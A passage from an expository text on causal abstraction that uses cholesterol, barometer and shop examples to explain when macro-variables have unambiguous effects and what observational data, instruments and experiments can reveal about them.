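On the left side, we intervene on the micro-model and then translate the result by adding up the probabilities of all the micro-states that correspond to the same macro-state. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the macro-model. Both sides must give the same distribution. In the terms of *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), interventions and transformations commute.

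The map ω, which translates micro-interventions into macro-interventions, must meet two conditions. First, every macro-intervention must correspond to at least one micro-intervention, so that there is some way to carry it out. Second, if micro-intervention A does everything that B does and also sets further variables, then A's translation must either do everything that B's does and set further variables, or be identical to B's.

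In the first cholesterol case, a macro-model with only total cholesterol and heart disease fails the test. By the first route, setting HDL to low and LDL to high leads to medium total cholesterol and a heart disease risk of 0.8, while setting HDL to high and LDL to low leads to the same total but a risk of 0.1. The only macro-intervention that fixes total cholesterol at medium and leaves heart disease free to respond is do(total cholesterol = medium). It gives a single distribution, which can't match both results. In the second case, both routes give a risk of 0.3, so the macro-model passes.

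Whether the model passes also depends on which interventions the modeler allows. Suppose someone raises HDL and leaves LDL alone. Total cholesterol will then be medium for the 60% of people whose LDL is low, and high for the other 40%. No macro-intervention has this result, since setting total cholesterol gives everyone the same value. The model passes only if every allowed intervention sets HDL and LDL together.

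Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give an example with a similar restriction. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A macro-model that records only each group's total vote and the winner is an exact transformation, as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. If someone could change one person's vote, it would be unclear which macro-intervention this corresponds to.

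Because exactness depends on which interventions are allowed, restricting the list can also hide an ambiguity. In the first cholesterol case, a modeler could allow only interventions that produce medium cholesterol through high LDL. An exact transformation would then exist, with a heart disease risk of 0.8 for medium cholesterol, but this risk would be wrong for any treatment that works by raising HDL.

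Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averages can pass the test under certain conditions. Suppose that n causes X₁, …, Xₙ affect m outcomes Y₁, …, Yₘ, and that raising Xⱼ by one unit raises Yᵢ by aᵢⱼ. If every cause's effects on the outcomes add up to the same total, a, then the average outcome is an/m times the average cause, plus noise. For example, suppose two taps supply two tanks. If no water leaks, the tanks receive 10 litres a minute between them whether the taps run at 10 and 0 or at 0 and 10, so the average flow from the taps determines the average flow into the tanks. If half of the second tap's water leaks away, the tanks receive 10 litres a minute in the first case and 5 in the second, so the average flow from the taps no longer has a single effect. Even without a leak, how fast a particular tank fills may depend on which tap is open.

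Exactness ensures that each macro-value has a single effect under the allowed interventions, but it has no bearing on the other two requirements. For example, leaving a model unchanged is an exact transformation, even if its variables make many pointless distinctions.

### Why exactness is not enough for abstraction

A good abstraction leaves out only inessential differences. Beckers and Halpern argue that an exact transformation can leave out essential ones too. One reason is that it compares only probabilities, which can be the same even when the causal relationships differ. Consider a batch of lamps, half of which have their switches wired backwards. For each lamp, the position of the switch determines whether the lamp is on. But if we turn on all the switches, half the lamps light up, and if we turn them all off, the other half do. A macro-model in which the switch has no effect and each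 lamp is on with probability 0.5 gives the same probabilities, so it is an exact transformation. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise describes an exact transformation whose macro-model is missing a causal relationship. It also shows that a transformation can stay exact when τ swaps equally probable values in a way that makes no causal sense.

Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which has to work for every possible distribution of the noise terms. The macro-model of the lamps fails because it gives the wrong answer for a batch in which all the switches work normally. Total cholesterol might fail too, even in the second case. Of the people who reach medium through high HDL, 30% get heart disease, as do 30% of those who reach it through high LDL. But the people who would get heart disease with high HDL may not be the same people who would get it with high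 LDL. If they differ, the two realizations affect individual patients differently, and no uniform transformation exists.

Whether this matters depends on the question. It matters to a patient choosing between two diets, but not to a health authority that only wants to predict the number of cases. Some theories of causation can't express the distinction. For example, the framework of *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* takes the probabilities under interventions as basic instead of deriving them from equations, so the two models of the lamps would be identical in it.

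The other reason is that the modeler has too much freedom in choosing ω. Take a micro-model in which air pressure determines a barometer's reading, and a macro-model with the same two variables in which the reading determines the pressure. Suppose the only allowed interventions are on the pressure in the micro-model and on the reading in the macro-model. If ω maps "lower the pressure" to "push the needle down", both interventions result in low pressure and a low reading. The macro-model reverses cause and effect, yet it is an exact transformation of the micro-model, and even a uniform one.

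To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern let τ determine how interventions translate, and call the result a τ-abstraction. Setting the pressure to low restricts the micro-model to states with low pressure. Its translation must restrict the macro-model to the corresponding states, so it can only be "set the pressure to low". In the backwards model, that intervention doesn't change the reading, whereas a real barometer would fall. The two routes now give different results, so the model fails. Jun Otsuka and Hayato Saigo's definition starts from the causal graphs instead. It first requires a mapping from the micro-model's graph to the macro-model's graph that preserves the arrows, according to *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), a review of this literature.

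A strong abstraction must also work for every possible intervention on the macro-model, so a modeler can't hide problems by choosing a convenient list of interventions. In a constructive abstraction, each macro-variable has its own group of micro-variables, and the groups don't overlap. The formal definition in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) allows the modeler to leave out some micro-variables. In the second cholesterol case, HDL and LDL would form one group and heart disease another, and the modeler would have to leave out Diseases 1 and 2.

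Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful of these notions in practice. They conjectured that, given some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, because their macro-variables don't correspond to separate groups of micro-variables.

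### Approximate versions

Few macro-variables outside mathematics are likely to pass an exact test. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) builds on τ-abstractions to handle macro-models that only approximate the micro-model. The simplest way to relax the requirement of a single effect is to set a tolerance ε and require that P(Y | do(S = s)) and P(Y | do(S = s′)) differ by at most ε whenever s and s′ realize the same value. If the two ways of reaching medium cholesterol gave heart disease risks of 0.29 and 0.31, a tolerance of 0.02 would be enough. The first cholesterol case would need a tolerance of 0.7, which would rule out almost nothing.

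Woodward suggests several other ways to relax conditional irrelevance. We could require it to hold only for almost all micro-states, or only for those most likely to occur. We could require the macro-variable to account for most of the variation in the outcome. Or we could ignore micro-level differences that disappear quickly, as when a system soon settles into an equilibrium that depends only on the macro-variable. He accepts that each of these options allows some ambiguous manipulations.

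These relaxations can give different results for the same variable. The temperature of a gas fails any strict limit on the worst case because of a few atypical molecular arrangements, but it easily passes a test that allows rare exceptions. Allowing exceptions is riskier when people can choose the realization. Suppose that, in the first cholesterol case, 99% of the people whom current treatments bring to medium cholesterol get there through high HDL. Their average risk of heart disease is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.107, so total cholesterol looks nearly unambiguous. But a new drug that reached the same total through high LDL would give its users a risk of 0.8.

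## Why can observational data not show whether a variable's effects are distinctive?

We can work out from medical records how often people with medium total cholesterol get heart disease, but usually not whether their risk would be the same however they reached that level. One reason is confounding, which makes it hard to learn any effect from observational data. But even if we knew there was no confounding, the risk we observe at medium would still be an average over people who got there through high HDL and people who got there through high LDL, and very different pairs of risks can have the same average.

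Both obstacles make it hard to check that each value has one effect, on which the other two requirements for distinctive effects depend.

### Confounding

A correlation implies very little about an effect if there may be hidden common causes. Spirtes and Scheines note that in a linear model, any correlation between X and Y is compatible with any effect of X on Y. To see why, let U be a hidden variable that may affect both:

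X = aU + noise

Y = cX + bU + noise

Here c is the effect of X on Y. If we choose units that give all three variables a variance of 1, the correlation between X and Y is

r = c + ab.

Data on X and Y give us r, but not how it divides into c and ab. If r is 0.5, X may have an effect of 0.5, with no confounding. But X may have no effect, with a and b both about 0.7. Or X may lower Y, with c = −0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 1. Whatever c is, some values of a and b give the observed correlation.

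Researchers who can't run an experiment sometimes use an instrument, a variable that affects X, shares no causes with Y, and affects Y only through X. For example, the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used people's quarter of birth to estimate the effect of education on wages. American students with birthdays early in the year reached the legal leaving age after slightly less schooling. If quarter of birth has no other connection with wages, comparing people born at different times of year gives an estimate that family background doesn't distort. Critics have disputed that condition, but a good enough instrument can solve the problem of confounding.

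### Two populations with the same records

Now suppose that nothing confounds cholesterol and heart disease. Population A is the first cholesterol case from the previous section, in which HDL protects against heart disease and LDL causes it. In population B, total cholesterol alone determines the risk. In both populations, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk in A | Risk in B |
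|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In population A, the risk among people with medium total cholesterol is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or 0.61. Records of total cholesterol and heart disease therefore show the same risks in both populations: 0.40 at low total cholesterol, 0.61 at medium and 0.30 at high. Adding more patients wouldn't help distinguish the populations, because any set of such records is as probable in A as in B. Yet an intervention that sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium leads to a risk of 0.61 in B, however it is done. In A, it leads to a risk of 0.1 if it works through HDL and 0.8 if it works through LDL.

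The figure of 0.61 does have a causal meaning in population A. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, prove that if nothing confounds the micro-variables and the outcome, the observed risk is the effect of an intervention that reproduces the natural mix of realizations. Here, it would bring 27% of people to medium through HDL and 73% through LDL. Few real treatments would do this. The natural mix also differs between populations. If 40% of people had high HDL and 20% had high LDL, the observed risk at medium would be 0.29 instead of 0.61, even though the biology would be the same.

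Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two identical shops, each selling two products. Suppose one product costs £1 and the other £3, and their sales vary independently and by equal amounts. In either shop's records, each extra item sold goes with £2 more revenue on average. One owner sets total sales to a target by reproducing the usual mix of products, so each extra item brings in £2 on average. The other leaves sales of the cheap product alone and advertises the expensive one until total sales reach the target, so each extra item brings in £3.

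By the usual test, the relationship between total sales and revenue is confounded for the second owner, because the relationship she observes differs from the one she finds by intervening. But no hidden variable affects both the sales of a product and the revenue from it. Whether there is confounding can therefore depend on how one intervenes on a macro-variable, so the two obstacles are not entirely separate.

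### Why instruments don't solve the problem

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, examine what an instrument reveals about a treatment made up of several components. Years of education, for example, include years of kindergarten and years of high school. Suppose that each extra year of kindergarten raises wages by β₁ and each extra year of high school by β₂, and that the instrument adds δ₁ years of kindergarten and δ₂ years of high school. In a linear model, the standard estimate of the effect of a year of education is

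(β₁δ₁ + β₂δ₂) / (δ₁ + δ₂).

The instrumental-variable estimate is an average of the two components' effects, weighted by how much the instrument changes each component. If a year of kindergarten raises wages by 4% and a year of high school by 10%, an instrument that only affects when students leave school gives an estimate of 10%. A government that used this figure to decide whether to add a year of kindergarten would expect 2.5 times the actual wage gain.

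The estimate is correct for every way of adding a year only if all the components have the same effect per year. Otherwise, it is generally correct only for interventions that change the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. Tsao and colleagues call such interventions "highly contrived". That seems too strong when a policy works in much the same way as the instrument. For example, an estimate based on leaving ages may well be a good guide to the effect of raising the leaving age.

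With two instruments, a researcher can compare the estimates and use the Sargan test to check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. In simulations with 1,000 observations each, the test detected unequal component effects well when both instruments were strongly correlated with the treatment, and hardly ever when both were weakly correlated with it. A clear difference could mean that the components have unequal effects or that one of the instruments affects the outcome directly. Tsao and colleagues prove that, in the linear model with normally distributed noise, data from one instrument and a treatment with components are indistinguishable from data from a simple treatment whose instrument also has a direct effect. Agreement between the estimates doesn't show that the components have equal effects either, because two instruments that change the components in the same proportions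 give the same estimate even when the effects are unequal.

### What extra measurements can show

Measuring HDL and LDL would distinguish population A from population B immediately. If that is impossible, measuring something that one of them affects may be enough. In both populations, high HDL makes Disease 1 much more likely, with the same probabilities as before. Among people with medium total cholesterol in A, the risk of heart disease is 0.36 for those who have Disease 1 and 0.77 for those who don't. The risks differ because 63% of those with Disease 1 reached the medium level through HDL, compared with 27% of everyone at that level. In B, the risk is 0.61 with or without Disease 1.

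Causes of HDL or LDL can serve the same purpose. Suppose half the people in each population eat a lot of dairy, and 60% of them have high LDL, compared with 20% of the rest. At medium total cholesterol, the risk of heart disease in A is then 0.70 for people who eat a lot of dairy and 0.45 for the others, while in B it is again 0.61 for both. Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this check for chains in which an earlier variable affects the outcome only through the macro-variable's components. If the earlier variable doesn't help predict the outcome once we know the macro-variable, the overall mix of realizations has the same effect as the mix found at each value of the earlier variable. The check therefore compares only mixes that already occur, and a new drug could produce a different one.

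A difference in risk suggests, but doesn't prove, that total cholesterol may have more than one effect. If smoking caused both Disease 1 and heart disease, people with Disease 1 would have more heart disease at every level of cholesterol, even in population B. In this example, we could detect the problem by looking at people with low total cholesterol, who all have low HDL and low LDL. If Disease 1 predicts heart disease among them, something other than the mix of HDL and LDL must be responsible. Most macro-variables can be realized in more than one way at every value, so this comparison is rarely available.

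Finding no difference doesn't prove there is a single effect either, because the components may themselves be mixtures. Suppose high LDL comes in two equally common forms, and people who reach medium total cholesterol through them have heart disease risks of 0.41 and 0.81. The average is 0.61, the same as for people who reach medium through HDL in population B. Disease 1 depends only on HDL, so it would not predict heart disease among people with medium total cholesterol. Even measuring HDL and LDL would show no difference in risk, although treatments that each produced only one form of LDL would have very different results.

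*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic check for cases where the components are measurable. The check tests whether the macro-variables have the same pattern of independencies as the groups of components they summarize. In one example, two outcomes each equal A + 2B plus separate noise. The sum A + B fails the check because the outcomes are independent given A and B but not given the sum, since A + 2B can still vary when A + B is fixed.

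However, a macro-variable can pass the test and still have ambiguous effects. In population A, heart disease depends on HDL and LDL taken together, and it also depends on total cholesterol. If these are the only variables, the two patterns of dependence match, so total cholesterol passes. Ninad and colleagues accept this because they want to find out whether cholesterol, understood as the pair of HDL and LDL, causes heart disease at all, not to predict the result of setting the total.

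### Inference with and without the assumption of unambiguous manipulation

Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that it doesn't matter how one sets a variable. Spirtes and Scheines worked out what one can reliably infer with and without this assumption. In their example, a researcher measures total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2 (which LDL causes). The researcher assumes the causal Markov condition and a form of faithfulness, and allows for hidden common causes. The table covers population A and a case in which total cholesterol alone determines the risk of heart disease, as in B, but with risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Columns marked "unambiguous" assume unambiguous manipulation, and those marked "any" don't.

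| Effect | A, unambiguous | A, any | Total fixes risk, unambiguous | Total fixes risk, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either disease on the other | None | None | None | None |
| Either disease on total cholesterol or heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Total cholesterol on either disease | None | Can't tell | None | Can't tell |
| Total cholesterol on heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Same as observed risk | Same as observed risk |
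| Heart disease on either disease | None | Can't tell | None | None |
| Heart disease on total cholesterol | Can't tell | Can't tell | None | None |

("Either disease" means Disease 1 or Disease 2.)

With the assumption, the table gives the effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1 as "none". This is false, because a treatment that raises total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the risk of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. The error comes from the rule that when two variables are independent overall but dependent given a third, the third is normally an effect of both, or of their causes. The two diseases fit this pattern. They are independent in the population as a whole, but among people with medium total cholesterol in A, 49% of those with Disease 1 also have Disease 2, compared with 78% of those without Disease 1. An algorithm that follows the rule therefore draws arrows into total cholesterol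 and rules out any effect of total cholesterol on the diseases. Without the assumption, the answer for the effect on Disease 1 is "can't tell".

The table also contains an exception, because when total cholesterol alone determines the risk of heart disease, the researcher can infer its effect from observational data, even without assuming unambiguous manipulation. Disease 1 and Disease 2 make this possible. Among people with the same total cholesterol, Disease 1 would help to predict heart disease if a hidden common cause affected both total cholesterol and heart disease, or if HDL and LDL had different effects. It doesn't help, which counts against both possibilities. The inference still assumes that this independence is a sign of a single effect rather than a coincidence like the one with the two forms of LDL.

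A researcher who assumes ordinary faithfulness has already assumed that total cholesterol has an ambiguous effect on heart disease. HDL and LDL each affect heart disease and together define total cholesterol. This graph does not imply that they are independent of heart disease given the total. They are independent only if the risk at a medium total is the same for both combinations of HDL and LDL that produce it, and faithfulness excludes independencies that hold only for particular parameter values. Spirtes and Scheines modify the principle to allow exceptions of this kind.

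Such exceptions would be rare if the numbers were random. The causal coarsening theorem, which concerns variables learned from raw data, relies on a similar argument. But the numbers may be equal for a reason, as in the standard model of the neuron, where only the overall voltage affects the signal.

Spirtes and Scheines don't have a general procedure. If Disease 1 and Disease 2 are dependent, but independent given another measured variable, reinterpreting the output of existing algorithms no longer gives answers that are both reliable and informative. In the examples they tried, the data contained signs of the problem, but they could not say in general when data would contain such signs.

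### Detecting an ill-defined variable from its noise

Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, call a variable like total cholesterol ill-defined when its components have different causal roles with respect to the other variables in the set. They show that tests of independence alone can't identify such variables. Suppose dairy raises LDL and olive oil raises HDL. Dairy and olive oil are then independent overall but dependent given total cholesterol, as are Disease 1 and Disease 2. An algorithm that responds to this pattern by drawing arrows into total cholesterol is right about the foods but wrong about the diseases.

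Their solution is to examine noise terms, or shocks. An ordinary variable has its own shocks, but a variable defined as the sum of others doesn't. Suppose we measure total cholesterol, Disease 1 and Disease 2 on continuous scales. Shocks to HDL affect total cholesterol and Disease 1, and shocks to LDL affect total cholesterol and Disease 2. Each disease also has its own shocks, but no shock affects total cholesterol alone. If we measured dairy and olive oil instead of the diseases, total cholesterol would have shocks that affect neither food, because other things also change HDL and LDL.

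Casini and colleagues prove that this difference is enough to identify an ill-defined variable. Suppose X and Z are independent, but each depends on Y, and they become dependent given Y. If Y also has no shock of its own, then Y is ill-defined and has two components, one affecting X and the other affecting Z. The proof assumes that there are no feedback loops, that shocks are independent and add to a variable's other causes, and that the Markov condition and faithfulness hold among the variables that are not defined in terms of others.

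To use the result, one must first recover the shocks from data. Independent component analysis, a statistical technique that separates mixed signals, can do this if the shocks aren't normally distributed. But the basic technique can't recover more shocks than there are measured variables. Here there are four shocks and three variables, so one would need a more difficult version. Casini and colleagues take the pattern of shocks as given and don't test the method on data.

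The condition that Y has no shock of its own is also easily violated. Laboratory error in measuring total cholesterol would count as a shock, as would variation in a third form of cholesterol that affects neither disease. In either case the theorem would no longer apply, even though total cholesterol would be as ill-defined as before.

Less helpful variables give weaker results. If the researcher measures dairy, total cholesterol and Disease 1, then total cholesterol has a shock of its own, because LDL varies for reasons other than dairy and doesn't affect Disease 1. Casini and colleagues prove that certain patterns show a variable to be well defined. Dairy has such a pattern in this set, but total cholesterol and Disease 1 don't. Total cholesterol may be an ill-defined cause of Disease 1, Disease 1 may be an ill-defined cause of total cholesterol, or the two may have a hidden common cause.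 Measuring more variables might decide between these possibilities.

### When some combinations never occur

Population A includes people with every combination of HDL and LDL, but the records don't distinguish them. Observational data can also fail because some combinations never occur. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a limit on what anyone can learn from such data. Among all the causal models that fit the data perfectly, some pair disagrees about the largest share of possible interventions. For any method that uses only the data, there is at least one of these models that, if true, would make the method wrong on average about at least half that share of interventions.

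Both models fit the data, so the method gives the same answers whichever model is true. Where the models disagree, those answers must be wrong for at least one of them. The method's errors for the two models therefore add up to at least the amount of disagreement, so the larger error is at least half that amount.

Collecting more data removes this limit if every relevant combination of causes eventually occurs. For cholesterol, more data would help if the records included HDL and LDL, since even the rarest combination occurs in 8% of people. The theorem doesn't directly cover records that include only total cholesterol, but the same reasoning applies. With such records, any method must give the same answer for populations A and B about the risk after setting total cholesterol to medium through HDL. The true risks are 0.10 and 0.61, so the answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

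Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrate this limit of observational data with neural networks trained on images of three handwritten digits. One digit selects which of the other two matters, and the correct label depends on whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green. After training on up to 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks gave the wrong label 26% of the time, because they had learned to use color instead of shape. When one digit in ten had a random color, the error rate fell to 3% as the number of training images grew.

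The proposed remedy is to intervene. The researchers start with a set of candidate models, repeatedly carry out an intervention for which the remaining models predict different results, and discard those that predict the wrong one. They stop when the remaining models all predict the same result for every permitted intervention below a chosen cost. If the true model was in the original set, these shared predictions are correct, even for interventions that nobody carried out.

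If the true model isn't in the set, the procedure can still end with a guarantee, but a false one. The researchers built three networks that ignored an internal unit that all the candidate models relied on. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit, 97% of runs at the highest cost limit ended with a false guarantee, because the candidates all predicted the same effects for the unit. Twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false guarantees. A study of cholesterol could go wrong in the same way if every candidate model treated total cholesterol as a single cause, because the procedure would never compare a treatment that raises HDL with one that raises LDL.

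## Can an experiment show it?

An experiment can remove confounding, but a single experiment doesn't show whether a variable has only one effect. Suppose researchers run a trial in population A, where HDL protects against heart disease and LDL causes it. They randomly assign each patient to a placebo or to a drug that brings total cholesterol to medium by giving the patient high HDL and low LDL. In the treated group 10% get heart disease, compared with 48% of the placebo group. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 10% is accurate to about two percentage points. But an equally sound trial of a drug that produced the same total through high LDL would have found a risk of 80%.

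Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in such a trial would indicate that the result depended on how the researchers changed total cholesterol. It would be just as hard to spot a drug that works differently in different patients. If the drug brought 55% of patients to medium total cholesterol through high LDL and the rest through high HDL, their risk would be 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.485. This is almost exactly the rate without treatment, so the researchers would probably conclude that setting total cholesterol to medium makes no difference. Each patient either gets heart disease or doesn't, so the researchers couldn't tell from the overall rate that some patients had a risk of 0.8 and others a risk of 0.1. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden ambiguity may help to explain why some experiments fail to replicate, and why observational and experimental studies sometimes disagree.

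### Setting the same value in several ways

The natural test is to set the variable to the same value in several ways and compare the results. Researchers could randomly assign patients to the HDL drug or the LDL drug, check that both groups reach the same total cholesterol, and compare their rates of heart disease. In population A, twenty patients per group would almost always be enough to detect the difference. Small differences require much larger trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between risks of 0.29 and 0.31, researchers would need about 8,200 patients per group.

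Researchers learn more when two methods of setting a variable give different results than when they give the same result. According to Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that Y would be y if an intervention set X to x is about all such interventions, at least in the background circumstances of interest. One method that gives a different result is therefore enough to refute it, while matching results from several methods support it only if those methods are representative of the untried ones. Two drugs that raise HDL through the same mechanism, for example, will give the same result. Researchers learn more by comparing methods that work through different mechanisms, but to choose such methods they need some idea of the variable's components.

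A difference in results can also come from a drug's side effect. Suppose total cholesterol has a single effect on heart disease, but one of the drugs also lowers blood pressure. The two groups will then have different rates of heart disease, because that drug acts by a route that bypasses cholesterol and so breaks Woodward's third condition. Dong distinguishes interventions that are ambiguous because the effect itself is ill defined from those that are merely unsuitable for identifying a well-defined effect. The researchers need a better drug if the difference comes from a side effect, but a better variable if the two ways of reaching medium really have different effects. Epidemiologists face both problems when a treatment comes in several versions. A side effect can also hide a real difference by offsetting it.

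The dispute between Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet over whether life could arise spontaneously from lifeless matter shows how hard it can be to rule out side effects. *Identifying intervention variables*, by Baumgartner and Drouet, describes it as largely a disagreement about what certain experiments did to air. Experimenters passed the air through sulphuric acid, heated it strongly or filtered it through cotton to remove anything living. Believers in spontaneous generation could object that these treatments also destroyed a lifeless component of the air that was needed to produce life. Acid, heat and cotton have little in common, so it would be surprising if all three destroyed the same unknown component. But using three methods doesn't exclude this, and someone who already believed in the component might find it less surprising.

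### Psychological interventions

Changing one thing at a time is especially hard in psychology. To test whether depression causes insomnia, Baumgartner and Drouet describe the obvious experiment of giving depressed patients an antidepressant and seeing whether they sleep better. The result is informative only if the drug has no effect of its own on sleep, so researchers must first study its side effects.

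We could try other treatments for depression, such as psychotherapy or exercise, but therapy may also reduce anxiety, and exercise may make people physically tired. All three treatments could improve sleep even if depression had no effect on it. With cholesterol, a blood test at least shows how much a drug has changed HDL and LDL. Researchers usually measure depression with questionnaires, many of which include questions about sleep, so a treatment that only helped people sleep would lower their depression scores. Leaving out those questions would solve this problem, but it would still be hard to tell how much a treatment had changed a patient's mood rather than, say, their anxiety or expectations.

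The philosopher Markus Eronen argued in 2020 that psychological interventions typically change several variables at once, and that measurement problems make it hard to find out which ones. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that patients in a trial slept better because they were less depressed, though not a reason to distrust the trial's finding that a drug or a course of therapy improved their sleep.

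### When does an action count as an intervention?

If an experiment seems to contradict a causal theory, a defender of the theory can always say that the experimenter didn't carry out the right intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary conversation in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will vary as before. Omar does something that makes B always 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says that he must have intervened on A too. He tries something else, and this time B is always 5 and A varies as before. Sofia concludes that she was right. But she would accept an action as the correct intervention only if it gave the result she had predicted, so her prediction could not have failed.

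Sofia's complaint about the earlier attempt may well have been justified, since people do make mistakes in experiments. To study when such complaints are legitimate, Jørgensen and colleagues separate three things that the word "intervention" tends to run together:

- An action is something that people do in the world. Each action results in some probability distribution over the measured variables.
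- An intervention is an operation on a causal model. It replaces the rule by which one or more variables depend on their direct causes.
- An interpretation specifies which actions count as which interventions. An action may count as one intervention, several or none.

A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions match the results of every action that counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues don't assume that the world itself works like a causal model, so a given set of variables may have no valid model.

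They then consider four conditions that one might expect any interpretation to meet:

1. If an action has the same results as the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as a particular intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeler is considering.
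4. An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies between variables that the causal graph rules out.

Each condition seems reasonable, but together they lead to a general form of Sofia's mistake, making it impossible to refute a model that fits the observational data. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an interpretation meets all four, an action that changes the distribution of the measured variables counts as an intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention.

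To prove this, suppose an action counts as an intervention d, such as setting B to 5. By condition 4, its results have all the independencies that the graph implies, so some intervention b in the model would produce exactly these results. We construct b by replacing every variable's rule with the one we observe under the action. If b wasn't on the modeler's list of interventions, we add it, and by condition 3 the action still counts as d. By condition 1, the action also counts as b. By condition 2, the model must predict the same results for d as for b. Since it predicts the actual results for b, it must predict them for d too.

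The barometer example shows that the four conditions do little to rule out a bad model. In one such model, the reading causes the storm. Setting the needle to "low" by lottery made storms no more likely, which ought to refute this model. But a defender could say that whoever pushed the needle also changed how storms depend on the reading. The push would then count as an intervention on both variables, and the model makes no false prediction about such an intervention. This excuse is always available for a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, because such a graph implies no independencies.

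### An experiment on total cholesterol

Under a less forgiving interpretation, an experiment can refute a model of total cholesterol, even if the experimenter has never heard of HDL or LDL. In a simplified example from Jørgensen and colleagues, LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero stands for an average level, so values can be negative. Heart disease is a continuous score:

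Heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise

Total cholesterol is LDL + HDL, so its variance is 2. Its covariance with heart disease is 2 − 1 = 1. The slope of heart disease on total cholesterol is the covariance divided by the variance, or 1/2. A model in which each unit of total cholesterol raises heart disease by 1/2 therefore fits the observational data perfectly. The table shows the effects of three treatments that each raise average total cholesterol by one unit. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss the first and the last, and the result for HDL alone follows from the same equation.

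| Treatment | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Predicted mean heart disease | Actual mean heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL only | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Raise HDL only | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Raise both equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If raising LDL counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, the difference between 1/2 and 2 refutes the model. Under the circular interpretation, raising LDL doesn't count. After this treatment, heart disease scores are 1.5 higher than they were before for people with the same total cholesterol, so a defender of the model can say that the treatment intervened on heart disease as well as on total cholesterol. The only treatment in the table that counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone raises LDL and HDL equally, and the model happens to be right about that treatment.

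As with Zhu and colleagues' two shops, whether the relationship counts as confounded depends on how one sets the macro-variable. Researchers who found a slope of 1/2 in medical records and 2 in a trial that raised only LDL would normally suspect a hidden common cause, and could end up looking for one that doesn't exist. If their trial had raised LDL and HDL equally, they would have found 1/2 there too, and might have concluded that the records were reliable for any treatment.

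### Ways to make refutation possible

Avoiding the circular interpretation requires giving up at least one of the four conditions. Giving up only condition 4, on new dependencies, doesn't help much, because experiments could then refute some models whose graphs have missing arrows, but not a model with an arrow between every pair of variables. Jørgensen and colleagues also construct an interpretation that violates only condition 3, but they don't expect it to be useful. They consider three other options in more detail.

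One option is to allow only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its direct causes. Any variable that isn't a target must still depend on its direct causes or, if it has none, keep its original distribution. This gives up condition 1, since matching the results of an imperfect intervention is no longer enough for an action to count as an intervention. Raising LDL does count as an intervention on total cholesterol, because heart disease still depends on the total, so the experiment refutes the model.

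The drawback is that a flawed experiment can refute a good model. Suppose a coin toss determines who gets a drug, but everyone in the trial also gets better nursing than usual, which changes patients' chances of recovery with and without the drug. As long as recovery still depends on the drug, the trial counts as an intervention on the drug alone. If recovery rates differ from the model's predictions, they refute the model, even if it is right about what the drug does under ordinary care.

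Another option is to insist that every action behave like an intervention on a single variable. An action that sets B to 5 then counts as an intervention on B, whatever else it does. It may also count as an intervention on A, which violates condition 2. Omar's failed attempt would refute Sofia's model even if A really does cause B. On this interpretation, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid:

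- A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease predicts a mean of 1/2 where the actual mean is 2.
- A model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol predicts that an intervention that raises the mean heart disease score to 1 will raise mean total cholesterol by 1/6. But raising LDL by half a unit raises the heart disease score to 1 and total cholesterol by 1/2.
- A model without an arrow can't account for the correlation.

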